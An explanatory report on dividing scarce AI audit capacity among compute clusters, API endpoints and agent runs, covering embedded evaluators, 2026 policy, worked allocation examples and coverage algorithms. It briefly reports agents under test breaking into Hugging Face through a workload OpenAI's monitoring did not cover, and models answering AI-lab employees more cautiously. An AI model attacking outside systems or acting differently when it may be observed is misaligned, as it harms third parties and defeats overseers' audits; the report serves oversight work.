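# Allocating limited audit capacity across AI compute clusters and API endpoints whose activity changes

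## What is audited, by whom, and why most of it goes unchecked

An AI audit checks whether an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, follows a rule. The rule can be a statute, a company's published safety policy, the terms a customer accepted or a clause in an agreement between governments. For the largest developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and measure its practices against relevant standards. This work is slow and expensive, and a large developer runs far more computation than anyone could review afterwards. Audit allocation is the problem of deciding which part of that computation to examine.

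### Clusters, endpoints and agent runs

A compute cluster is a group of servers, fitted with AI chips and joined by a fast network, that train or run models together. An auditor mostly checks which jobs ran on the cluster, for how long and on how many chips, and whether that matches what the operator declared. The evidence is job logs, hardware inventories, power readings and, for a closer look, the code and the saved versions of the model.

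An API endpoint is an address where a customer's software sends requests for a model to answer. At an endpoint, the auditor reads the requests and answers, along with the account and the time, to check whether anyone is using the model for a forbidden purpose or whether a safeguard failed to stop them.

An agent run is one execution of a task by a model that works in steps. At each step, the model issues a command or a search and takes in the result, and a run can last for days. The record of a run, called a transcript, may contain a single bad command among thousands of routine ones.

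The same activity can appear in several records, so what an auditor finds depends on which one they check. Suppose an agent in training starts attacking an outside website. The cluster's job log shows an ordinary training job, and the network log shows some odd outbound requests. Only the transcript contains the agent's commands.

A *channel* is a place where an auditor can examine AI activity separately, such as a compute cluster, an API endpoint, a customer account or a stage in an agent pipeline. *Audit capacity* is the total checking effort available in a period, measured in audit-days, reviewed records or money. A *violation* is activity in a channel that breaks the rule the audit is meant to enforce. *Detection probability* is the chance that an audit of a channel finds a violation that is present. It does not measure how common violations are or how likely a channel is to be audited.

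### Three auditors

The company itself sees the most, because it holds its customers' requests, the transcripts of its own agents, the job logs of its clusters and the names behind the accounts. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the safety testing of models still happens inside the companies that build them. Cost limits how much of its own traffic a company can check. It can have a second model read every transcript, but that model occupies chips that could be serving customers, and people can follow up only a small share of what it flags. Promises of confidentiality also limit which staff may open a customer's records. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that audit themselves, given the record of self-auditing in other industries.

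An outside evaluator working inside the company addresses that worry but sees less than the company does. The fullest arrangement so far is at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which hosts six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Because customer data is excluded, METR's team cannot audit customers' API traffic, which leaves Anthropic as the only auditor of that traffic.

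Qualified people are also in short supply. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, and that nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks. He also thinks giving an auditor a million documents is no more useful than giving them none, because auditors mainly need to talk to staff. Policy guidelines described in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* cover areas from cybersecurity and privacy to mental health and physical safety, and would have auditors examine the incentives inside the company as well. Audit capacity is therefore largely divided by specialty, so a privacy specialist with ten spare days can do little about a backlog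 of cluster logs.

An inspector verifying an agreement between states would have the least direct access to the activity being audited. This role is still largely hypothetical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still lists coordination with China as a step for the United States to pursue, and the progress he applauds so far consists of an incident-reporting hotline and some encouragement of further cooperation. An inspector would probably see buildings, chips, power use and whatever records the host government agreed to release, perhaps through random checks of computing records. Every visit would be limited by what the host consented to, and both sides would have military and commercial secrets to protect. An inspector who wanted to see a different log might have to negotiate for it, whereas a company's own monitoring team could just open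 it.

### The position in December 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit can support. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as the baseline for advanced AI generally. Level 2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the company as a whole, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. They consider Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information the company supplies. If that includes the list of channels, a cluster missing from the list will never be audited, however the auditor allocates time. Brundage and colleagues also call for rapid growth in the number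 of audit providers without a loss of quality, which implies that present capacity is too small.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Companies made larger promises that autumn. On 12 September, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) recounts that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later that month also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

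METR's team began at Anthropic in October. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the others.

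| Evaluator and host | Effort | What it examines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Internal systems, roughly as the company's risk teams see them | NDTV |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Early stage | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | NDTV |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | Whether models try to subvert their controls in training, evaluation and internal use | Apollo Research |
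| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Transluce |
| METR at OpenAI | Access and resources by agreement | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably also its monitoring | Mowshowitz |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Model internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Mowshowitz |

Much of the allocation in that table was decided before any evaluator arrived. METR sets its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run that the agreement had already specified. That run is a sensible choice because it is the largest, but METR's findings concern only that run, and OpenAI's other training runs got no audit-days from this assessment.

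Critics mostly complain about access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both pledges have shrunk somewhat because companies with nothing else to hide still have intellectual property to protect. That seems fair, though METR's access at Anthropic comes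 close to the original wording, while none of the four arrangements at OpenAI does.

California has passed laws on who may audit AI. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes his Senate Bill 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as a voluntary framework that sets expertise, method and independence requirements for "independent verification organizations". Because it is voluntary, it does not require developers to give auditors access. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. In Illinois, an audit requirement takes effect in 2028.

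In November a panel convened by California's governor went much further, calling for independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the panel wants auditors to be licensed and the state to consider assigning them to companies, instead of letting companies hire their own. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations aren't binding until the legislature acts. If it does act, the number of channels to examine will jump without a matching increase in qualified people.

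In his essay of 30 November, Amodei calls for federal laws on testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the testing he proposes would let the government block models it judged unsafe.

None of these measures determines how an auditor should divide its time. Krywko reports that there is no standard even for what a rigorous audit involves. Brundage and colleagues offer a rule of thumb about timing: deep periodic reviews for slow-moving things such as governance and safety culture, reviews triggered by events such as a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of fast-moving things such as API behaviour. This matches the kind of check to the speed of change, but it doesn't provide a way to divide, for example, a hundred audit-days among forty clusters.

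### Why the choice is hard

Three features of AI activity get in the way: it is uncertain, it changes, and the audited party may react.

The first difficulty in allocating audits is that the auditor doesn't know where the violations are. Past incidents are a poor guide because they were found where somebody happened to look or where the damage was obvious. Part of METR's task at OpenAI is to search for failures that the company's existing tests and monitors overlooked. An auditor therefore has to learn how often violations occur in each channel while also trying to catch current ones, and an audit that helps with one may not help with the other. Statisticians and computer scientists call the study of this trade-off online learning.

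Audit findings also go out of date. Developers adjust models and the surrounding software, and users change their habits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A clean result from a cluster in March is weak evidence about the same cluster in May, when it may be running a different model for a different team. The closest mathematical model is the restless bandit, in which only a few of many processes can receive attention at a time and all of them keep changing, whether or not anyone is watching.

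The people and systems being audited can react to the audit, unlike pipes being checked for leaks. A customer who breaks the rules can move to an account that nobody is monitoring. A company can steer evaluators toward its systems with fewer problems, and evaluators who hope for another contract may not push back. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Models can also respond differently to different users. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce found such differences when they gave models the same tasks but varied the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but answers to employees of AI laboratories tended to be more cautious. Chiodo concludes that auditors must sample a model's behavior when it has no indication of being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is unconvinced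 by random sampling of interactions for human review because it does not help anyone anticipate new problems. The two are partly addressing different problems. Random checks make it harder to prepare for an audit, while anticipating a new kind of failure takes experiments, and a capacity plan can include both. The theory of inspection games addresses the first problem, how to check on someone who wants to avoid being caught.

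### Where to look, and how well

An audit programme can fail by choosing the wrong channel or by examining the right one poorly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The three researchers who later investigated the incident were in the right place, but they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them admitted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details.

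A made-up example shows the trade-off between auditing more endpoints and auditing each one more thoroughly. One of 200 endpoints contains a violation, and the auditor has 20 audit-days. A one-day audit has a detection probability of 0.3. If the auditor picks 20 endpoints at random, the chance of finding the violation is 20/200 × 0.3, or 3%. A two-day audit has a detection probability of 0.5, but the auditor has time for only ten, so the chance falls to 10/200 × 0.5, or 2.5%. Doubling the length of each audit raises the chance here only if it more than doubles the detection probability.

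Now suppose the auditor keeps to one-day audits and gets a reliable tip that the violation is in a particular group of 40 endpoints. The chance of finding it rises to 20/40 × 0.3, or 15%. Perfect one-day audits of randomly chosen endpoints would have only a 10% chance. But if the logs of those 40 endpoints hold no trace of the violation, the detection probability is zero, and the auditor won't find it even with the tip.

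## Listing the channels and choosing what to maximise

In that example, every endpoint was equally easy to audit. Real channels differ in how easy they are to audit and in how much damage a violation would do, and an auditor needs to write down these differences before dividing time among the channels. The table below lists them for four invented channels. The auditor has six audit-days, and each channel contains at most one violation. If a channel contains a violation, each audit-day spent there has a 0.5 probability of finding it, independently of the other days.

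| Channel | Cost per audit | Chance of a violation | Harm if one occurs | Detection probability per audit | Overlap | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 day | 0.02 | 100 | 0.5 | None | 2.00 |
| B | 1 day | 0.06 | 20 | 0.5 | None | 1.20 |
| C | 1 day | 0.40 | 2 | 0.5 | None | 0.80 |
| D | 1 day | 0.12 | 2 | 0.5 | None | 0.24 |
| All | | 0.60 expected violations | | | | 4.24 |

A might be a training cluster where a breach is unlikely but very serious, and C might be a busy endpoint where customers often break minor terms. The units of harm are arbitrary, so only the ratios between the harm values matter.

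### What goes in each column

Cost can be treated as a fixed budget or as a price for each audit. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considers both cases for auditors checking people who may misreport. With a fixed budget, the auditor ranks the possible audits and works down the list until the budget runs out. With a price, the auditor stops when the next audit is worth less than it costs. These costs include more than staff time. METR (2026) estimates that its investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in API credits. Audits also take up the time of the people being audited. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that auditors question researchers on whether they understand the work their AI systems produced, with a cap on the time any one unit has to give. Such a cap limits the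 audits in a single row of the table, however valuable more of them would be.

Detection probability depends on the effort spent on an audit and on what the auditor may see. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measured audit performance at every combination on a grid of access, data and compute levels, and concluded that rules should specify all three together. The experiments covered only three audit tasks, so it would be a mistake to copy their curves into a table for a different kind of audit. One channel may still need several entries in the table, such as one for a day with job logs alone and another for two days with full transcripts.

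The chance of a violation is the auditor's *belief*, a current probability that new evidence should change. Harm involves two judgements. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) uses one number for how much harm a system does in some respect and another for how important it is to society to reduce that harm. Engineers can help estimate the amount of harm, but they have no special authority on its importance.

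Channels overlap when one audit can find violations in more than one of them. Suppose A and B share a network gateway, and a day spent on its log has a 0.3 chance of finding a violation in A and the same chance of finding one in B. That day catches 0.3 × 2.00 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.96 units of expected harm, nearly as much as a day in A. A day in A is then worth 0.70 instead of 1.00, because the gateway log may already have exposed the violation, and using the full 1.00 would count the same discovery twice.

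### Five objectives

Let xⱼ be the number of audit-days in channel j, qⱼ the chance of a violation there, hⱼ the harm and aⱼ the amount of activity. If a violation is present, xⱼ audit-days detect it with probability dⱼ = 1 − (1 − p)^xⱼ, where p is the probability of detecting it in one day. With p = 0.5, the detection probabilities for one, two and three days are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875.

| Objective | Formula | What the auditor has to know |
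|---|---|---|
| Share of activity examined (coverage) | Σ aⱼeⱼ ÷ Σ aⱼ, where eⱼ is 1 if any audit reaches channel j and 0 otherwise | Activity |
| Expected number of violations found | Σ qⱼdⱼ | Chance, detection |
| Expected harm caught | Σ qⱼhⱼdⱼ | Chance, harm, detection |
| Lowest detection probability | The smallest dⱼ | Detection |
| Time since last audit | The largest tⱼ, to be minimised, where tⱼ is the time since the last audit of channel j | Audit dates |

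Deterring violations is another possible aim, but it depends on how the audited party responds, which none of these columns records.

To maximise harm caught, the auditor compares what each further day adds. The first day in A catches half of 2.00, or 1.00, and the next two each catch half of what remains, adding 0.50 and 0.25. Two days in B add 0.60 and 0.30, and one day in C adds 0.40. These six gains are the largest available and sum to 3.05. The next largest is 0.20, from a second day in C. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) derives the general condition for a shared budget in a model where the value of an audit is deterrence. It shows that, at the best allocation, the last dollar buys the same value in every channel that receives part of the budget. An auditor who must assign whole days can only approximate this condition.

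Maximising violations found works the same way with qⱼ in place of qⱼhⱼ. To maximise the lowest detection probability, the auditor puts one day in every channel, which gives each a detection probability of at least 0.5. Raising that minimum to 0.75 would take eight days, more than the auditor has, so the two remaining days go where they catch the most harm, as shown in the last row below.

| Objective | A | B | C | D | Harm caught (of 4.24) | Violations found (of 0.60) | Lowest detection |
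|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm caught | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.05 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Violations found | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Lowest detection probability | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.92 | 0.32 | 0.5 |

### What speaks for and against each

Anyone with the audit log and the activity figures can verify coverage without trusting the auditor's guesses about violations. But a superficial audit counts as much as a thorough one. If D handles 70% of all requests, auditing it for one day gives 70% coverage but reaches under 6% of the expected harm. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on checking systems with limited resources, uses a stricter formula that multiplies each item's weight by the probability that the checks resolve it correctly. This gives the share of violations found if the weight is qⱼ, and the share of harm caught if the weight is qⱼhⱼ.

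After the audits, the auditor can count the violations found and compare the total with the forecast. But an auditor judged on that count will keep going back to C. In the example, A gets no audit days, although it accounts for 47% of the expected harm.

Harm caught is the objective closest to the purpose of auditing, but it is also the easiest to get wrong because it multiplies two estimates. Many organisations score severity from 1 to 10, and *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* cautions that arbitrary severity scores do not amount to a measure of risk. Suppose the auditor scores the four harms 10, 5, 2 and 2 instead of 100, 20, 2 and 2. Although the ranking is unchanged, A's allocation drops from three days to one and C's rises from one to three. The auditor may also catch a violation too late to prevent the harm. In the same paper's illustration, which uses assumed rates, a defender prevents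 83% of harmful events if the response is instant and 46% if it takes 30 seconds.

Maximising the lowest detection probability requires no estimate of chance or harm, so it protects against errors in either. The loss is small in this example, at 0.13 units of harm, or about 4%, but it rises sharply if one channel is hard to audit. If a day of auditing D had only a 5% chance of finding a violation, an auditor maximising the minimum would spend three of the six days there and still guarantee a detection probability of only 14%.

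A sensible compromise is to set a minimum everywhere and use the remaining capacity for another objective. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) does this for audits of AI agents. It keeps the probability of an audit at or above a fixed minimum and directs the remaining audits to the cases whose outcomes are hardest to predict, using a random pilot round to identify them. It aims to estimate precisely how agents perform, so on the invented figures it would favour C over A, because C's chance is nearest one half. Bodkin and colleagues leave more to judgement. Auditors may choose work because it is important, because it shows warning signs, to spread audits across units, or at random, and some choices are random so that trends are visible.

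Choosing the channel with the longest time since its last audit requires only a calendar and directly limits how out of date findings become. With forty clusters and four audits a week, auditing them in turn keeps the latest audit of each cluster no more than ten weeks old. However, a cluster that changes its workload daily gets the same attention as one that has run the same job for months, and the audited party can work out which cluster is next. Setting a target audit rate for each channel is more flexible. In *Fast Resource Management Algorithm for Passive Surveillance Systems*, Pikman, Šůcha and colleagues (2025) schedule radio receivers that can observe only some frequencies at once. Each target has a goal for how often to observe it, and the scheduler minimises the total shortfall, with no credit for exceeding a goal. An auditor could give a fast-changing channel a weekly goal and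 a stable one a quarterly goal, though Pikman and colleagues tested the idea only on receivers.

### If the estimate for A is wrong

A's three days depend on an estimated 2% chance of a violation, a figure an auditor may have little evidence for. If the true chance is 10%, five times the estimate, the allocation that catches the most harm gives four days to A, one each to B and C, and none to D. This moves one day from B to A. Keeping the original plan would catch 10.05 units of harm instead of 10.38, a loss of 3%.

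If the true chance is 0.4%, five times lower than assumed, the best allocation is one day on A, three on B, two on C and none on D. That is two fewer days on A than in the original plan, which would catch 1.65 units, 11% less than the 1.85 caught by the best allocation.

The allocation moves so little because each day spent on a channel halves the value of the next day there. A factor of five is only about 2.3 halvings, and the other channels absorb part of the change. The forecast of harm caught changes much more. The auditor expected to catch 3.05 units but would catch anywhere from 1.65 to 10.05, so a plan can be close to the best available even when its forecast is off by a factor of three.

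The assumption that audit-days are independent is at least as doubtful. Suppose half of all violations leave no trace in the records, and the first audit-day always finds the other half. One day still has a detection probability of 0.5, but a second day adds nothing. The plan that gives three days to A, two to B, one to C and none to D then catches 2.00 units, while one day in each channel catches 2.12. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves more generally that two sets of checks can have the same average success rate and the same correlation between attempts, yet differ in how much they find after many repetitions.

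### How the list is drawn up

The choice of how many rows to list affects the allocation. Suppose D's operator splits D into three endpoints, each with a third of D's chance of a violation. An auditor maximising the lowest detection probability must now assign one of the six days to each channel, and the harm caught falls from 2.92 to 2.12 even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Maximising harm caught avoids this particular problem, because the new rows are even less valuable to audit than D was.

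Splitting a cluster also makes its old detection probability wrong. If A is split into two halves, an auditor who spends a day in one half has only half the records to go through and might find a violation there with probability 0.75. Spending one day in each half then catches 1.50 units, the same as spending two days in the undivided cluster. An auditor who copies the old probability of 0.5 into both new rows would expect to catch only 1.00.

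Merging channels has the opposite effect, because the average hides the channel where violations are hard to detect. Suppose two channels are equally important, and one audit finds a violation with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Treating them as one channel with a detection probability of 0.5 gives an estimated 87.5% chance of detection after three audits each, but the true average is 63.5%.

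Bodkin and colleagues define each item to be audited by its purpose and effect, regardless of size, so hundreds of agent runs serving one experiment count as one contribution. This seems a good default for channels too, because renaming an account or splitting a job wouldn't create a new entry in the list.

Merging channels by owner can make the list much shorter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware, calculates that five companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites, which together held an estimated 44% of AI compute. A list of five owners is easier to manage, but a single detection probability could not describe everything that Amazon owns.

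Changing the objective doesn't help a channel that is missing from the list, because that channel isn't counted in the sums, the lowest value or the time since last audit. The guaranteed 0.5 in the example covers only A, B, C and D. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) accordingly starts an audit by identifying that there is an AI system to examine.

Good lists can still have large gaps. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset likely covers 10–20% of the systems that meet its definition. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Epoch finds sites through news, satellite imagery and earlier research, so the missing sites are probably more obscure than those it includes. Sites that an operator deliberately leaves undeclared are even harder to find.

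The company under audit may also set the limits of a list. OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation, 26 June to 13 July 2026, which excluded earlier training. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's own monitoring of its models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads, and the attack came from a research evaluation. Even perfect monitoring of every coding session would therefore have missed it. OpenAI now aims to cover every workload in which a model is connected to tools.

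### Coverage of what?

An auditor could describe the plan that maximises harm caught as achieving 75% coverage, since it reaches three of the four channels. If D, the unaudited channel, handles 70% of requests, the same plan covers 30% of requests. The three audited channels carry 94% of the expected harm, and the audits would catch 72% of it. All four percentages are correct, but a reader given only one of them, without its denominator, can't tell how much went unexamined.

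Financial regulators have published figures that show this kind of discrepancy. In fiscal 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined 10% of about 11,000 registered investment advisers, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC Investor Advocate* (2015). InvestmentNews' *SEC's White defends coverage of investment advisers* reports that those examinations covered about 30% of an estimated $55 trillion under management. The 10% figure matters more if the concern is small advisers defrauding their clients, and the 30% figure matters more if the concern is the bulk of investors' savings.

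Coverage also depends on the total number of channels, which can change. An SEC official told Fortune (2016) that with over 500 new registrants a year it was "very difficult to increase coverage". At a 10% examination rate, the agency would need about 50 more examinations each year to maintain that rate. AI channels can multiply much faster, since a customer can open several accounts in an afternoon. An auditor can also raise coverage from 75% of channels to 100% without doing another audit, by deleting D from the list. A coverage figure therefore needs to be reported with the unit counted, the list used and the date of that list.

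## Placing auditors for a single period

Dividing six days among channels A to D required only a sorted list, because each audit reached only one channel. When records overlap, as with the gateway log that A and B might share, the auditor needs to find the combination of records that reaches the most customer accounts. For now, we assume that the auditor knows which accounts each record shows and that nothing changes until the period ends.

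### The maximum coverage problem

Suppose there are n possible audits, and audit i reaches the set of accounts Aᵢ. Each account u has a weight wᵤ, which could be its number of requests or the harm expected from it. Every audit costs the same, and the auditor can afford k of them. The maximum coverage problem is to choose a set S of at most k audits that makes

F(S) = Σ wᵤ, summed over every account u that at least one audit in S reaches,

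as large as possible. An account counts once, however many audits reach it. Dividing F(S) by the total weight of all accounts gives the coverage.

The simplest exact method is to try every combination. A computer can quickly check the roughly 848 million ways to choose 10 audits out of 40. Choosing 20 out of 200 gives about 1.6 × 10²⁷ combinations, which would take about 50 billion years to check at a billion per second. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the list. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

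Good solvers skip most of the combinations, though, so they can solve some cases quickly even though the problem is hard in general. Khorasanian (2026), in *CAGE*, compared methods for choosing a set of software tests that runs as many lines of a program as possible. On a program with 1,115 lines to reach, an exact solver found the best selection when the budget was 20% or 40% of the cost of running every test. Those selections were easy to confirm as the best because they reached every line. At smaller budgets, the quicker methods still fell measurably short. An auditor with a few dozen candidate audits should probably try an exact solver first, and use approximate methods when there are thousands of accounts and log points to choose from.

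### The greedy rule and its guarantee

The usual approximate method relies on diminishing returns. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, give the standard definition. A function f that assigns a value to each set of audits is *submodular* if, for every set A contained in a larger set B and every audit e outside B,

f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B).

Coverage satisfies this because if e covers an account that the larger set misses, the smaller set misses that account too. It is also monotone, meaning an extra audit never lowers it.

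The greedy rule has four steps:

1. Start with no audits.
2. For each audit not yet chosen, work out how much weight it would add to what the chosen audits already reach.
3. Add the audit with the largest gain, breaking ties in any way.
4. Go back to step 2 until there are k audits.

Step 2 takes nearly all the computing time, but the auditor can usually avoid recomputing every gain. Gains can only fall as the set grows, so a gain computed in an earlier round is an upper limit on the current gain. The auditor first recomputes the gain for the audit at the top of the old ranking. If it is still higher than the old gains of the other audits, the auditor adds that audit without recomputing the rest. Golovin and Krause report that this often speeds up the calculation by several orders of magnitude.

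Golovin and Krause credit Nemhauser and colleagues, in a 1978 publication, with the bound on how far the greedy rule can fall short of the best plan. The proof is short. Let O be the best possible set of k audits, with value OPT, and let Sᵢ be the greedy set after i picks.

Adding all of O to Sᵢ gives a set worth at least OPT, because extra audits never lower the value. The members of O would therefore add at least OPT − f(Sᵢ) between them. By submodularity, the gains they would each bring on their own sum to at least as much. There are only k of them, so at least one has a gain of (OPT − f(Sᵢ))/k or more, and the greedy pick is the largest gain available. Each pick therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to OPT. After k picks the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × OPT, and so

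f(Sₖ) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] × OPT.

That is 75% of the best value for two audits and 65% for ten. As k grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that no fast method can guarantee a share higher than 1 − 1/e, about 63%, for every k, unless all NP-hard problems have fast solutions. Haghtalab, Laszka and colleagues state in *Monitoring Stealthy Diffusion* that finding k sets that reach more than this share is NP-hard even when k sets that reach everything are guaranteed to exist. This limit concerns the worst possible inputs. On ordinary ones, the greedy rule usually does much better than 63%.

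### When the greedy rule misses, and when it is exact

The greedy rule can miss the best plan even with only six accounts, three log points, and an auditor who has time to read two logs.

| Log point | Accounts it shows |
|---|---|
| P | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Q | 1, 2, 3 |
| R | 4, 5, 6 |

P shows the most accounts, so an auditor following the rule reads it first. Most of those accounts also appear in Q or R, so reading Q next adds only account 1, and reading R next adds only account 6. Either way, the auditor ends with five accounts. Reading Q and R would have reached all six.

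Five out of six is 83%, above the guaranteed 75%. Coverage can fall to exactly 75%, though. With eight accounts, one log might contain accounts 1 to 4, another 5 to 8 and a third 3 to 6. Each contains four accounts, and if the auditor breaks the tie in favour of the third, either of the others adds only two more. The auditor then covers six accounts, when the first two logs together would have covered all eight.

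In both examples, swapping one chosen log for the one left out reaches every account. Khorasanian measured how long it takes a computer to check for such swaps, using a budget of 5% of the total test cost. On one Java program, following the greedy rule with single swaps reached 27 more lines of code and took 11.3 times as long. On another program, a search that also tried double swaps reached five more lines and took about 715 times as long. An extra minute of computing is trivial next to an audit-day, so single swaps are nearly always worth trying.

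With channels A to D, the greedy rule gave the best possible plan. A day in one channel did not change the gains in the others, so a plan's value was the sum of its gains, and no six-day plan could beat the sum of the six largest gains. Each additional day in a channel added less than the one before, so an auditor who always took the largest available gain collected those six. This result also depends on every day using the same amount of the budget.

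The assumption that gains fall matters most. Suppose an auditor must spend a full day arranging access to a fifth channel, then catches 2.00 units of harm there on the second day. The first day has a gain of zero, so the greedy rule would never send anyone there. Because the gain rises on the second day, the objective is no longer submodular and the guarantee no longer applies. The auditor can fix this by listing the two days as a single audit, but that audit takes twice as long as the others.

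### Unequal costs, caps and audits that fail

The guarantee changes with the constraints an auditor works under. Every row below assumes a monotone, submodular objective, and the shares are proven minimums.

| Situation | Method | Guaranteed share of the best plan | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | Greedy | 63% | None |
| Unequal costs | Greedy by gain per day, or the best single audit if that is worth more | 32% | Each audit fits the budget by itself |
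| Unequal costs | Try every starting set of up to three audits, then gain per day | 63% | Same |
| Caps per site or team | Greedy within the caps | 50% | None |
| Caps per site or team | Fractional plan, rounded at random | 63% on average | The objective is coverage |
| Audits may fail, plan fixed in advance | Greedy on expected gain | 63% of the best fixed plan | Known failure chances |
| Next audit chosen after the last result | Greedy on updated beliefs | 63% of the best adaptive plan | Adaptive submodularity |

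When audits take different amounts of time, ranking them by gain per day can produce a very poor plan. Suppose the auditor has ten days. Reading an endpoint's log takes one day and catches 0.3 units of harm, while a full cluster audit takes all ten and catches 2.0. The log catches more harm per day, 0.3 units against 0.2, so the auditor reads it first and then has too few days left to audit the cluster. The plan catches only 15% of the harm that the cluster audit would have caught.

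Comparing the finished plan with the best single audit and keeping the better one prevents this. If the budget is B days, the same argument as before shows that at least one audit in the best plan has a gain per day of at least (OPT − f(S))/B. So ranking by gain per day would guarantee 63% of OPT if the auditor could exceed the budget on the last pick. The value of the plan without that pick plus the value of the pick alone is at least that much, so the better of the two is worth at least half of 63%, which is the 32% in the table. Khorasanian's fastest method for budgeted problems includes this comparison.

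In 2004, Maxim Sviridenko showed how to restore the 63% guarantee by trying every starting set of up to three audits and filling the rest of the budget with the audits that gain the most per day. This is manageable for 40 candidate audits, which have 9,880 trios, but 1,000 candidates have about 166 million.

Caps can arise because a host admits only one team at a time or a privacy specialist can't audit a cluster. Suppose a general team can audit site X or site Y, and a second team has clearance only for X. Auditing X reaches 10 accounts, and auditing Y reaches 9 others. The greedy rule treats the two teams as equally good for X. If it sends the general team there, the second team has nothing useful to do, and the auditors reach 10 accounts instead of 19.

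The greedy plan always achieves at least half the value of the best plan. Each greedy assignment displaces at most one assignment in the best plan, and the displaced assignment would have added no more value at that point than the one chosen. The total value displaced is therefore no larger than the value of the greedy plan. Nguyen, Scalosub and Zheng (2013) proved this for weighted coverage in *On Quality of Monitoring for Multi-channel Wireless Infrastructure Networks*, extending earlier work by Chekuri and Kumar. A more elaborate method brings the guarantee back to 63%. A computer can quickly find the best plan that allows fractional assignments, such as 0.6 of a team at X and 0.4 at Y. The method then uses these fractions as probabilities to draw one site for each team.

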